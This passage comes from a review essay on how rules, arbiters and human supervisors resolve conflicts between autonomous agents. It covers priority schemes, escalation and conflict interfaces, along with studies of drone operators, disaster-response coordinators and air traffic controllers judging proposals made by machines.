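2. If only a removable obstacle blocks a plan, the agent builds a longer plan that removes the obstacle first. For a busy vehicle, TIGER can build one plan that pauses the current task and another that ends it.
3. TIGER considers such a longer plan only if the current task isn't nearly finished, the new task has at least as high a priority, and some current guidance recommends the plan.
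4. The agent ranks the candidates. A plan's score is the sum of the priorities of the guidance it satisfies, minus the sum of the priorities of the guidance it violates.

Suppose the guidance on medical emergencies has priority 8 and "Don't abandon surveys" has priority 5. A truck is halfway through a survey when an emergency arises. Ignoring the emergency scores 5 − 8 = −3, ending the survey scores 8 − 5 = 3, and pausing the survey scores 8 + 5 = 13. The truck pauses the survey, which has the highest score. Step 2 added this option, which satisfies both instructions and so removes the apparent contradiction.

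Adding up priorities can let several minor instructions outweigh an important one. If three instructions, each with priority 3, oppose interrupting a survey, their total of 9 outweighs the medical instruction. A supervisor could cause the same problem by accident by giving one instruction three times in different words. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing software agents, avoids this by counting only the largest penalty when several flexible constraints overlap.

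Interrupting a task also takes work. Myers and Morley note that if a truck has already picked up supplies, the agent has to do something sensible with them, such as leaving them at a local depot for another vehicle. They wrote TIGER's clean-up procedures by hand, which was feasible because each task had fewer than five parts.

The TIGER researchers considered using a rule, the supervisor or a mixture of the two to decide whether an interruption is worthwhile. Writing a single formula for every case would require weighing quantities that have no common unit, while asking the supervisor each time may mean constant questions. Their example of a policy for the mixed approach allows an interruption only if the new task has higher priority and the recovery cost is below 0.5. TIGER used the fixed tests in step 3, which the researchers planned to replace with policies. They report no measurements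 of how well TIGER's choices turned out.

*Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001), an earlier paper on the same system, describes how the supervisor can reserve particular decisions. In one example, an agent must obtain permission before abandoning a survey task with a priority above 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, so priority determines who makes the decision as well as which task wins.

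### Priorities first, then arbitration or negotiation

Dovier, Formisano and Pontelli (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Coordination*, describe a system in which priorities are only the first stage of resolving conflicts. The agents plan separately but act in steps on a shared world. At each step, every agent sends its next action and the action's effects to a coordinating program, which the researchers call the supervisor, although it is not a person. Two actions conflict if they would give the same property of the world different values.

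The coordinating program first blocks the actions of low-priority agents. If a conflict remains, the designer can choose between two procedures. In one, the program either picks a single action at random or computes a maximal set of compatible actions, meaning that no rejected action could be added without a conflict. In the other, the agents negotiate, using instructions that their designers attached to each action, such as "forgo it" or "try again after 2 steps". When the program blocks an agent's action, the agent receives a failure message and may then retry, make a new plan or give up.

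In one example, agents a, b and c try to set the same value to 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Agents a and b have priority 0, which is the highest, and c has priority 2. The program blocks c, which will retry after 3 steps. If the program then breaks the tie alphabetically, a succeeds and b fails. If a and b follow their own instructions instead, a waits 2 steps and b gives up its action, so no agent acts.

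The negotiation procedure that Dovier and colleagues implemented can avoid this waste. The agents take turns, and the procedure stops as soon as the remaining actions are compatible. If a withdraws first, b's action can go ahead. The procedure always ends, because each action has a finite list of instructions and an agent that runs out of them withdraws.

If a designer does not declare an agent's priority, even by mistake, the agent gets 0, which is the highest rank. When the coordinating program decides a conflict, every agent involved has to wait for it, which the researchers recognise as a possible bottleneck.

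### Equal importance, permanent actions and partial information

In mobile phone networks, several control programs may adjust the same radio equipment, one to save energy and another to keep up with demand. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) propose a software layer to check these programs' actions. A program's priority would depend on how critical its service is, the operator's policies, and how soon it must act. The layer would then change, delay, reject or reverse the lower-priority action, depending on how easy that action is to undo, how much harm the conflict could do, and how much time remains.

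In Belter and Głąbowski's example, an energy controller wants to switch off a radio carrier (a band of frequencies that a station transmits on) because traffic is low. A second controller then predicts a rise in demand. The layer could reduce the carrier's power instead of switching it off, which saves some energy and keeps the capacity available. They report no experimental results for this design and leave several questions open.

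The designer of a priority function must decide what to do when two controllers are equally critical, or when their aims have no common measure, as with radio performance and the placement of cloud services. A random choice or "first come, first served" will always break a tie. That is harmless if the proposals matter equally. But a tie may arise because the ranking is too coarse, and then the tie-breaker settles a question the designer never considered.

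A priority function that measures only importance doesn't account for whether an action can be reversed. Turning a carrier back on is easy, but moving a running service to another site may be hard to undo. If an action is permanent and waiting would do little harm, it may be better to delay even the more important proposal until someone has checked it. Belter and Głąbowski suggest classifying actions by reversibility when the controller decides on them, and preparing a compensating plan for any that the software can't simply reverse.

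A rule may also lack the information it needs. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) concerns networks in which independent programs called xApps share control. It describes a database that links each setting to the performance measures it is known to affect. In an "implicit" conflict, a measure changes although the database contains no such link, so rules based on the database could not have anticipated the conflict. When a decision's assumptions are only partly known, Belter and Głąbowski recommend treating the decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay as they were when the controller made it.

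On the power grid, Poudel and colleagues had to write a rule without knowing what the agents wanted. Many classical methods assume a coordinator that knows the whole state of the system and every agent's objectives. That assumption fails when different companies supply the agents and keep their objectives private. Their fixed formula uses concessions as a substitute. In each round after the first, an agent's weight is

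(distance from its opening proposal to the last average) / (distance from its present proposal to the last average).

An agent that has halved its distance from the average gets a weight of 2. But an agent that opens with an exaggerated demand has more room to move toward the average, so it may gain weight without giving up anything it wanted. The weight also grows very large as an agent nears the average, and Poudel and colleagues warn that extreme flexibility can produce unpredictable results.

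Each procedure ran 20 times from the same starting conflict, and the outcomes were scored for each agent from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Procedure | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediating agent | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Plain average of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure made the outcomes more consistent and fairer but less efficient. The scores support the conclusion about efficiency, since both agents scored higher under direct negotiation than under the fixed formula. They don't show a gain in fairness, because the gap between the agents' average scores was 0.07 under both direct negotiation and the fixed formula, and 0.12 with the mediator. The researchers judged fairness from individual trials. All the trials used the same hour of the same simulated day,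 so they provide little evidence of how the formula would handle other conflicts.

### The case for rules, and the answer "undecided"

Speed is the clearest argument for rules. Some of the network controllers that Belter and Głąbowski discuss run on cycles of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and no person could judge a conflict in that time. Rules are also consistent, and people can review them in advance, when there is time to argue about the weights and try extreme cases. *SARC* therefore requires designers to settle conflicts through declared precedence or escalate them. It rejects negotiation between agents in ordinary language, on the grounds that nobody can audit the result.

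*Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) tested a simple rule-based arbiter on AI agents that were pulling a mobile network's capacity settings back and forth. The arbiter reduced the swings in one user group's quota from 10.4 to 1.4, and those in total capacity from 8.4 to 0.4. It rejected 548 proposals over five runs, 537 of them (98%) because the quotas would no longer have fitted within total capacity, and the other 11 because a setting had changed too recently. Most of the rejected proposals came from one agent that kept trying to reduce capacity to save resources, and almost all of that agent's proposals were rejected. The network became stable, but the rule had fixed in advance how much spare capacity counted as too much.

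The main argument against rules remains that the people who write them leave things out. Even the weighted score omits the 20 minutes that make it possible to save both flights. Weights also go out of date. An operator might choose 0.7 for urgency when most deliveries are blood samples, and still be using it a year later when most are routine medicines. Either the supervisor has to revise the weights during operation, or engineers have to estimate new ones from the supervisor's past choices.

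Some conflicts may not be worth settling. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) compares the expected loss from leaving a conflict alone with the cost of intervening and the loss that would remain afterwards. Giving precedence to the higher-priority program is one of its six possible interventions, which also include cancelling or weakening an action.

A rule can also return "undecided" and escalate the conflict to the supervisor, but it is hard to specify when it should. An obvious test is to escalate if the scores are close, for example within 0.1. With equal weights, the drones' scores differ by 0.05, so the rule would escalate the conflict. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they differ by 0.17, so the software would send A to the pad and B into a field without asking anyone. A wide margin shows only that the result is clear under the chosen weights, which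 may be wrong.

Testing a range of weights is safer. If the operator considers any urgency weight from 0.5 to 0.7 reasonable, the rule should choose a drone only if that drone wins at every weight in the range. Here B wins at 0.5 and A at 0.7, so the result is "undecided". Rulebooks allow a similar test. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* notes that earlier researchers dealt with unordered rules by listing every complete order compatible with the rulebook. If the same option wins under every such order, the way the unordered rules are ranked does not affect the result.

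Neither test can detect a fact that is missing from the scores. To guard against such omissions, the operator can keep the condition that the software must ask before forcing an aircraft down. The software would then ask in the charging-pad case under any weights, as long as it can predict how far B can fly.

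## How the supervisor compares proposals and chooses

If the software at the charging pad can't determine which drone goes first, it has to send the operator a question that a busy person can answer within minutes. "Drones A and B both need the pad. Which first?" gives the operator very little information. Many operators would fall back on "medical first", the rule that led to drone B ending up in a field.

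### What the question has to contain

| What the operator needs to know | At the charging pad |
|---|---|
| What each agent is trying to do | A is carrying a blood sample, and B is inspecting a power line |
| Why the proposals clash | Both need the only pad, and A would occupy it for 30 minutes |
| What follows from each option | If A goes first, B lands in a field. If B goes first, both flights continue, provided B leaves the pad within 20 minutes |
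| What the operator can undo | The operator can call B off the pad early, but nobody can undo a forced landing |
| How long there is to decide | 4 minutes, if B needs 2 of its last 6 to reach the pad |

The last two rows matter most to an unsure operator. Letting B go first leaves time to reconsider, because the operator can still end B's charge while A has battery left, whereas the decision to let A go first becomes final within minutes.

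Several of these needs appear in older work on software assistants. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for programs that share work with a person. Among other things, such a program should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting when it is unsure what the user wants, time its questions to suit the user's attention, limit the harm from wrong guesses, and let the user refine its results.

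Horvitz's test program, LookOut, estimated from the text of an email how likely the reader was to want an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the reader, or went ahead and filled in the calendar. Leaving aside the option of asking, Horvitz compares the expected value of acting with that of not acting. They are equal at the probability

p* = loss / (loss + gain),

where the gain is how much better acting is than not acting if the user wants the action, and the loss is how much worse it is if the user doesn't. The program should act only above p*.

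Suppose the drone software could send B to the pad without asking the operator. If the gain is 0.6 and the loss is 0.8, it should do so only if the probability that the operator would agree is at least 57%. If the operator can reverse the move with one click, the loss might fall to 0.2 and the threshold to 25%. The software can therefore act with less certainty, and ask the operator fewer questions, when an action is easy to undo.

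LookOut also gave partial help. When it couldn't identify the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month. The drone software could similarly discard any charging order that the batteries make impossible and show only the rest.

Horvitz wrote about one person and one program, where the uncertainty was about what the person wanted. A supervisor of several agents may have clear wishes but still not know whether B can reach the pad, so the message also has to indicate how reliable its predictions are.

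### OrchVis, a screen for conflicts between software agents

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes an interface that supplies much of this information for a team of agents based on language models. In its example, a user asks for a trip to San Francisco. An orchestrating agent, which divides the work among the others, turns the request into goals for the flight, hotel and itinerary. The user can edit these goals before any work starts.

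Zhou separates goals from tasks. "Have a confirmed ticket under $400" is a goal, while searching for flights and applying a coupon are tasks that may achieve it. The screen shows progress on the goals and hides the tasks until the user opens them. Each goal has conditions that a program can check. Some are hard constraints, and others are soft ones that count towards the result without being essential. As the agents work, a verifier reports whether each goal has been achieved and gives it a satisfaction score:

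S = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints).

λ sets the weight of the soft constraints. Zhou gives no value for it, but its value matters if a user compares options by score. Suppose a hotel goal has four hard and four soft constraints, and λ is 0.5. A booking that meets every hard constraint and one soft one scores 1 + 0.125 = 1.125. A booking that breaks one hard constraint but meets all the soft ones scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. A user could spot the problem from the separate report of whether the goal has been achieved, but would choose the wrong booking by score alone. Keeping λ below 1 divided by the number of hard constraints, here 0.25, prevents this.

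In Zhou's example, the outbound flight clashes with an evening show. The interface highlights both goals and opens a panel that shows which agents' work is involved. It lists possible repairs and their predicted effects on progress, risk and cost. Meanwhile, the orchestrating agent pauses only the affected branches of the plan. If the user accepts a repair, the plan changes and work resumes. If not, a language model generates alternatives for the affected part.

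Pausing only those branches saves time, but the software has to identify them correctly. If it misses one, an agent might book a hotel for the first night while the user is still deciding whether to fly a day later. Zhou's description also doesn't include a countdown or a way to mark steps that are hard to reverse, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

Zhou leaves a user study to future work, so there is no evidence yet that people resolve conflicts better with OrchVis. In *From Conversation to Orchestration* (2025), Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues note that controlled user studies of systems with several agents are still scarce. *AgentGUI* (2026), a newer tool, lets a person observe and manage long-running agents of different makes in one interface.

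*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) reports a user study that comes closer to the problem. Its 131 participants worked on a planning task using an interface that explained which goals conflicted and how to resolve the conflicts. Of these, 65 chose from fixed questions and received template answers, while the other 66 could also ask questions in their own words, which a language model interpreted. However, the goals all belonged to one planning task, so the participants were not choosing between rival agents.

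### Changing the rule instead of picking a winner

Schömbs and colleagues describe an online seller with two agents. The sales agent offers a large discount to close a deal quickly, and the pricing agent rejects it to protect the price structure. If the seller has the final say every time, the agents save little work, but if a mediating agent decides, the seller may lose control over important decisions. Schömbs and colleagues therefore ask how users could set limits within which the software may resolve conflicts by itself.

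The seller could, for example, allow any discount up to 15% instead of ruling only on this one. Similarly, the drone operator could send B to the pad, which settles one conflict, or give battery shortage more weight in the score, which also changes the result of later ones. With the new weight, the operator has fewer questions to answer if the conflicts are alike, but if they aren't, the change may correct this mistake and cause another later, when a sample is about to spoil.

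Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) tested what happens when operators can change an automated planner's weights during a mission (*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*). Thirty students and researchers, only one of them with military experience, each supervised four simulated vehicles: two reconnaissance aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles searched for and tracked targets, and the armed aircraft destroyed hostile ones after the operator approved. The vehicles bid for each task according to how much it would improve their plans, and the highest bidder got it. Operators could create search tasks and accept, reject or modify schedules, but they couldn't assign a task to a particular vehicle.

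Ten participants worked with a fixed formula. Another ten could make any one of five aims the top priority: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. The last ten could select any combination of these. The last two groups couldn't fine-tune the weights. A selected aim had a weight of 1 and an unselected one 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets dropped to 0 so that the planner wouldn't plan an attack without the operator's permission.

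Everyone flew two 20-minute missions, one with fixed instructions and one in which the instructions changed every 5 minutes. For example, one change was from covering as much area as possible without attacking anything to searching two particular areas.

The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in area covered, targets found, time spent tracking them or hostile targets destroyed over the whole mission. The single-choice group found more targets than either of the others in the first 5 minutes of the changing mission, when finding them was the main instruction. But three of its ten members also destroyed a hostile target while the instructions forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did.

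The groups had different levels of control over the weights, but they didn't differ significantly in the time they spent on the scheduling screen or the share of the mission they spent busy. The single-choice group made an average of 28.3 changes per mission, compared with 12.4 for the group that could combine aims. During the changing mission, the group that could combine aims was faster than the fixed-formula group on two of the four timed responses. In the unchanging mission, response times didn't differ significantly.

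Participants who could combine aims were better than the fixed-formula group at updating the status of unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. They also answered more questions about the mission correctly, though this difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). They rated their own performance and confidence highest of the three groups, although their mission results showed no such advantage. They were no more satisfied with the planner's schedules, and one of them wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things".

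These results support giving operators some control, since it improved their awareness and took no measurable extra time. Clare and colleagues leave open whether operators choose better weights than a designer could. The comparison can't settle this because the fixed formula also measured different quantities from the adjustable ones.

An earlier experiment described by Clare and colleagues shows the same thing more clearly, though it had only six participants. The instructions encouraged participants to maximise the value of the targets and minimise mission time. The interface that gave them no control over the weights produced the best plans by those two measures, but participants gave the highest ratings to the interface with the most control. They said afterwards that they had also considered other factors, such as risk. Participants may have made the plans worse, or the two measures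 may have left out something they cared about.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which satellite operators change the order of safety priorities. The programme, run by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, concerns satellites that inspect or dock with other spacecraft. A neural network proposes each movement, and a separate safety filter checks it. One version of the filter considers only commands that satisfy all the safety constraints and selects the one closest to the network's proposal.

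Each constraint appears as a tile on the operator's screen. The operator can drag tiles up or down to change their priority, set limits, or switch a constraint off. One constraint may require the satellite to turn towards the Sun to charge its battery, another to keep sensitive sensors pointed away from the Sun, and a third to face a ground station. If no orientation satisfies all three, a ranking can determine which constraint goes unmet. This resolves conflicts among one satellite's requirements, but not conflicts between two satellites.

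The team had also hoped to let operators change the weights of mission goals during flight, but judged the method too immature to include. Operators can instead choose among networks that engineers trained beforehand with different priorities, such as saving fuel or acting more aggressively, so they are limited to the combinations the engineers anticipated. The screen also shows several courses of action with predicted paths, and the operator can pick one or substitute a manual plan. Hobbs and colleagues show mock-ups of the screens and leave studies with operators to future work, so the effect of reordering safety priorities on real decisions is unknown.

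### Correcting one assignment and replanning the rest

As a middle course, the supervisor can fix one assignment and let the planner work out the others. Suppose the planner sends drone A to point X, B to Y and C to Z, but the supervisor wants A at Y. The supervisor fixes that pair, and the planner uses the same general rule as before to find the best way to divide X and Z between B and C.

*A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* (Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) compared this arrangement with fully manual allocation. Twenty pairs of participants searched for 20 hidden targets with six simulated drones. One member of each pair planned the flights, while the other watched the camera images and labelled targets. Each pair completed four runs of up to 10 minutes, two with each method. In one of the two runs with each method, three drones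 dropped out at unexpected times. After each run, the planners rated their workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire.

| Condition | Assignments made by hand | Planner's workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, no drones lost | 27.4 | 28.9 |
| Mixed-initiative, no drones lost | 5.7 | 35.2 |
| Manual, three drones lost | 24.5 | 31.0 |
| Mixed-initiative, three drones lost | 4.9 | 29.9 |

When drones dropped out, pairs using the automated planner made 32 fewer mouse clicks on average. But when no drones were lost, the workload rating was 6.3 points higher with the planner than without it, possibly because people had to keep checking its decisions. One participant reported watching each new allocation "from the corner of my eye".

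In their abstract, Ramchurn and colleagues say the mixed-initiative system produced lower workload and better performance in replanning. The workload claim holds only for the runs in which drones dropped out, where the difference was 1.1 points. The performance claim is based on completed tasks, which in those runs averaged 5.9 per pair with the automated planner and 2.6 without it. Results with the planner varied so much (a standard deviation of 8.1) that a few very productive pairs may account for much of the gap. The difference was significant for tasks that sent a drone to a single point (p = 0.041), but not for searches of a region or for all tasks together (p = 0.052).

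The purpose of the mission was to find targets, and the method had no significant effect on the number found. Half the pairs used the manual method first and half used the automated planner first, but the run with lost drones always came after the run without them. Performance declined over the session, which the researchers attribute to fatigue, so part of the apparent effect of losing drones may be due to the order of the runs.

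### When a person knows something the rule doesn't

Participants in the drone study noticed things the planner had left out. They said it didn't account for which tasks they wanted to prioritise and didn't avoid areas they had already explored. Some sent two drones to an important area in case one dropped out. The results show what the planner added to a person's work, but Ramchurn and colleagues had no condition in which the planner worked alone, so they couldn't measure what the person added.

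Operators in Clare and colleagues' experiment had to act on new mission instructions that arrived in a chat window, which gave them information the planner lacked. The single-choice group's early lead in finding targets suggests that people can use such information to get better results, but the evidence is weak because the participants who could combine aims had the same information and showed no such lead. Clare and colleagues also cite vehicle-routing experiments in which operators' interventions improved the results, although some operators did better than others.

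*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) examines individual decisions more closely through a disaster-response game. Players with phones walked around a university campus and had to evacuate targets before a virtual radioactive cloud reached them. Each target needed two players with particular roles, so an automated planner paired the players and gave them tasks. Although the players were people, the coordinators at headquarters had much the same job as a supervisor of autonomous agents. In one version, the planner sent its instructions straight to the players. In a later version, a coordinator had to approve the instructions first and could change them.

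Over two sessions of the later version, the coordinators changed 11 of the 45 assignments the planner proposed. In one case, the planner proposed a new target for two players who were already walking towards another. At least one of them had not pressed "accept", so the planner treated both as free. A coordinator worked out what had happened, told the planner to keep the existing assignment, and requested a new plan, and the players carried on without interruption.

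Here, a person supplied a fact that the rule lacked. But the players' positions were already in the system, so a programmer could have added a check for whether they were moving towards their target. A supervisor's knowledge may therefore be most valuable before someone writes it into the rule.

Another coordinator called the planner's opening assignments "stupid" and replaced three of the four targets with others close to the radioactive cloud. Two of the new assignments had to be cancelled, two players "died" in the game, and only one of the three changes ended in a rescue. The coordinator wanted to collect the distant targets first and gave too little weight to how the cloud would spread, which the planner had taken into account using a model.

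Players completed 72% of their assignments when a coordinator approved the plans, compared with 42% when the planner instructed them directly. Fischer and colleagues warn that the versions also differed in their interfaces and players. The share of all targets evacuated was almost the same, at 70% with approval and 71.8% without it. Approval may have reduced abandoned assignments without increasing rescues.

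The version without approval also showed that the planner's model of the players was incomplete. Players followed 91% of instructions that kept an existing pair together, but only 50% of those that required new pairs after a task and 22% of those that interrupted a task. The planner reshuffled pairs to shorten walking distances but ignored the time people spent arguing about the change or looking for a new partner. A coordinator can prevent such a reshuffle only by examining the plan. Some coordinators approved plans quickly and without discussion, including plans with unnecessary changes of partner.

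Fischer and colleagues suggest that the planner could simulate a coordinator's changes and show the likely outcome before they take effect. The coordinator who chose targets near the cloud would then have seen the danger in time to reconsider. A coordinator who knew something the simulation left out could still go ahead.

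## How air traffic controllers judge resolutions proposed by a machine

Air traffic controllers routinely resolve conflicts between aircraft's flight plans. When two plans could bring aircraft too close together, the controller has a few minutes to change one of them. This differs from supervising drones mainly because crews fly the aircraft. A pilot can question an instruction or ask for a different one, which a drone can't do unless someone has programmed it to.

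Researchers can measure this work unusually well because the minimum separation is a fixed distance and a simulator can present the same conflict to many controllers, or to one controller several times.

Unlike the conflict alerts described earlier, a resolution advisory suggests a solution, such as turning one aircraft 15 degrees to the right. The controller has to judge this solution, often while working out their own.

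### Strategic conformance

Controllers have not always welcomed resolutions proposed by a machine. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) notes that studies in several fields found people less willing to accept automation as it gained authority over decisions. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) attributes part of the resistance to differences in how people and machines solve problems. For example, an algorithm may always choose the shortest route, while a controller may prefer to put two conflicting aircraft on diverging courses.

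Strategic conformance is how closely the machine's solution and apparent reasoning match the controller's own way of solving the conflict. It doesn't measure quality, since a machine that copied a controller perfectly would also copy the controller's mistakes.

### Controllers judge their own solutions

The MUFASA project tested whether conformance affects acceptance by recording controllers' solutions and later presenting them to the same controllers as the machine's, so that the advice was certain to match their own. Westin reports that the experiment involved 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland. Twelve worked high-altitude traffic, three were finishing their training for it, and one worked in a control tower.

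In the first week, the controllers solved conflicts by hand in 16 two-minute scenarios, made by rotating each of four original scenarios to four angles and renaming the exit points. Each contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, with other traffic around them. All the aircraft stayed at one altitude, so the controllers could only change headings and speeds. A ring around the selected aircraft showed which headings were safe.

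Two weeks later, the same controllers worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advisories were conformal, meaning they replayed the controller's own solution to that scenario. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict safely but differently, for instance by moving the other aircraft. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. They said afterwards they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

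| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average agreement, in standard deviations from the mean | +0.234 | −0.234 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant, but traffic affected acceptance about as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Several said that under high workload they tended to become reactive and cut short their own assessment of the conflict, so they may have accepted some of the extra advisories because they lacked time to look for a better resolution.

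The experiment included both management by consent and management by exception, but the statistical analysis combined them, so it can't show which made controllers more likely to accept advice.

Controllers still rejected many of their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project page reports that they rejected 61 of 256, or 23.8%. (The 75.0% acceptance rate in Westin's thesis would mean 64 rejections.) If controllers rejected a quarter of an algorithm's advisories, the algorithm would therefore be doing no worse than a replay of their own solutions.

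The controllers may have rejected the resolutions without having changed their minds about the conflict itself. They had steered the surrounding traffic themselves in both sessions, so the aircraft nearby may not have been in the same positions. They had also had more practice with an unfamiliar display, and they may have disliked taking advice from a machine.

### Inconsistency, distrust of machines, or the display

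Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. All 14 first solved the same conflict by hand four times, with other scenarios in between to disguise the repetition. In that conflict, two aircraft, A and B, were crossing at right angles.

Whether a controller counts as consistent depends on how one describes the solution:

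| Controller's action | Aircraft moved | Aircraft that passes behind | Where the moved aircraft passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn A behind B | A | A | Behind the other |
| Turn B in front of A | B | A | In front of the other |
| Turn B behind A | B | B | Behind the other |

A controller who alternates between the first two actions always sends A behind B but moves a different aircraft each time. Alternating between the first and third actions always means turning one aircraft behind the other, but the aircraft that goes behind changes each time.

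The last column of the table shows that seven controllers consistently turned the aircraft behind the other, four consistently turned it in front, and three did each twice. All five experienced controllers were consistent by this measure, but they disagreed on which way was better. In finer detail, only three of the 14 consistently turned the same aircraft to the right.

Four repetitions are too few to prove much. Controllers counted as inconsistent only if they split their choices two and two, so three matching choices out of four were enough to count as consistent. Someone who chose by coin toss would meet that standard with probability 10/16, or 62.5%. Among 14 people choosing this way, about nine would count as consistent on average, compared with the 11 in the study.

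Westin later analysed the manual solutions from this experiment together with those from MUFASA. Controllers were consistent in broad decisions, such as whether to turn one aircraft in front of or behind the other, but not in details such as whether to turn it left or right or by exactly how many degrees.

The controllers' stated preferences didn't always match their actions either. Seven of the 14 had consistently sent A behind B, but when the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody chose that solution, and four said they would send B behind A.

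To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some advisories came from an air traffic controller and others from automation. The controllers rejected only one of 20 advisories, too few to compare the two sources. Two controllers reported accepting advisories they disagreed with. In the questionnaire, controllers rated the supposedly human solutions as safer and more like their own, even though the solutions didn't differ between the two sources.

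The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. One showed safe headings only at the aircraft's current speed, while the other showed them for every speed at once and made it easier to see which aircraft was causing the conflict. Trainees said the second version helped them understand the reason for a solution, but they accepted the same number of advisories with both. They accepted 14 of the 18 conformal advisories (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 others (66.7%), a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

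Westin and colleagues conclude that variation in controllers' own choices could explain the MUFASA rejections, but that the original experiment may have defined consistency in the wrong way. The follow-up doesn't show which explanation is right because it used solutions averaged over a controller's four attempts instead of repeating the crucial test with exact replays.

### Personal, group and optimised advice

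A later project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with advice from computer models. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 36 controllers took part in MAHALO's trials. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports 34 and analyses results from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

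Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six scenarios repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that did routine work and suggested a new heading when it detected a conflict. The advice came in three forms:

- Personal advice followed the controller's own habits. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each person, but had too little data, so they derived the advice from patterns in that person's solutions.
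- Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advice ignored controllers' preferences and aimed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

The researchers also varied how much the screen explained. It showed the suggested heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe options, or the heading and diagram with a written explanation that included the separation the advice aimed for. Controllers could accept the advice, change it slightly or replace it with a different manoeuvre, but only those in Sweden could reject it outright.

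If conformance always helped, personal advice would have received the highest ratings throughout. It didn't:

| Trial | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised | Personal, group |
| Italy, second conflict | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal, optimised | Group |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal, group | Optimised |

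One reason may be that the personal advice didn't closely reflect how each controller worked. A few controllers had solved a conflict the same way all six times, but most had varied which aircraft they moved, the direction of the turn or the distance they left between the aircraft. The optimised advice also differed between countries. In Italy it came early, with a target separation of 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles, while in Sweden it came late, with a target of more than 10.

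That distance seems to have mattered to controllers. Westin and colleagues split them into two groups, those whose usual separation was closer to the optimised advice and those whose was further from it. Seven measures, two countries, two conflicts and three displays give 84 possible comparisons between the groups. Eleven were significant, and ten of those favoured the closer group. Chance alone would produce about four significant results, although the measures overlap too much for this to be an exact test.

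More explanation didn't raise acceptance overall, and agreement sometimes fell. A controller who saw that the machine was aiming for 10 miles could tell at once that this was more than necessary. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation should help a person judge whether advice suits the situation, even if they then reject it.

Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that future systems look for the best solution but adjust it to the controller's preferences where appropriate. They consider separation distance a suitable setting to personalise. They also say controllers are more likely to accept personalised advice. The Swedish results fit that claim, but the results for the first Italian conflict contradict it, and the trials can't show whether better personal models would have removed the contradiction.

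### Choices change with the tools

A controller may also solve the same kind of conflict differently after getting new equipment. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, analysed 1,076 conflicts from a NASA simulation in 2012. Five front-line managers from the US aviation authority worked as controllers in neighbouring sectors, with the work divided in four different ways. The table gives the shares of conflicts resolved mainly by changing altitude and mainly by changing route or heading.

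| Division of work | Aircraft per sector | Altitude | Route or heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software warns of conflicts, and controllers speak all instructions | 18 | 83% | 10% |
| Software also hands some aircraft to the next sector and lets controllers test a change before giving it | 22 | 82% | 7% |
| Software also suggests resolutions, and controllers can send changes electronically to half the aircraft | 27 | 61% | 32% |
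| Software resolves conflicts itself within set limits, and controllers supervise | 36 | 19% | 75% |

The researchers raised traffic at each step because they expected the tools to leave controllers with too little to do. The totals therefore don't show the effect of the tools separately from that of traffic. The totals in the last row also count the software's choices together with the controllers'.

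Other comparisons suggest that controllers' choices depended partly on how they could send instructions. A new route takes a long time to read out over the radio but can be sent electronically in one message. Controllers used more route changes when both aircraft could receive such messages, but still relied mainly on altitude changes when neither could. Their earlier preference for altitude changes may therefore have come partly from wanting to keep radio calls short.

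Under the last arrangement, controllers and software still worked differently. Controllers resolved about a quarter or more of the common types of conflict by changing altitude, which the software rarely did. Controllers also acted earlier, but this is little evidence of anyone's judgment, because the software was set not to act more than eight minutes before the predicted loss of separation. A controller who stepped in at nine minutes was not rejecting the software's solution, because the software had not yet produced one.

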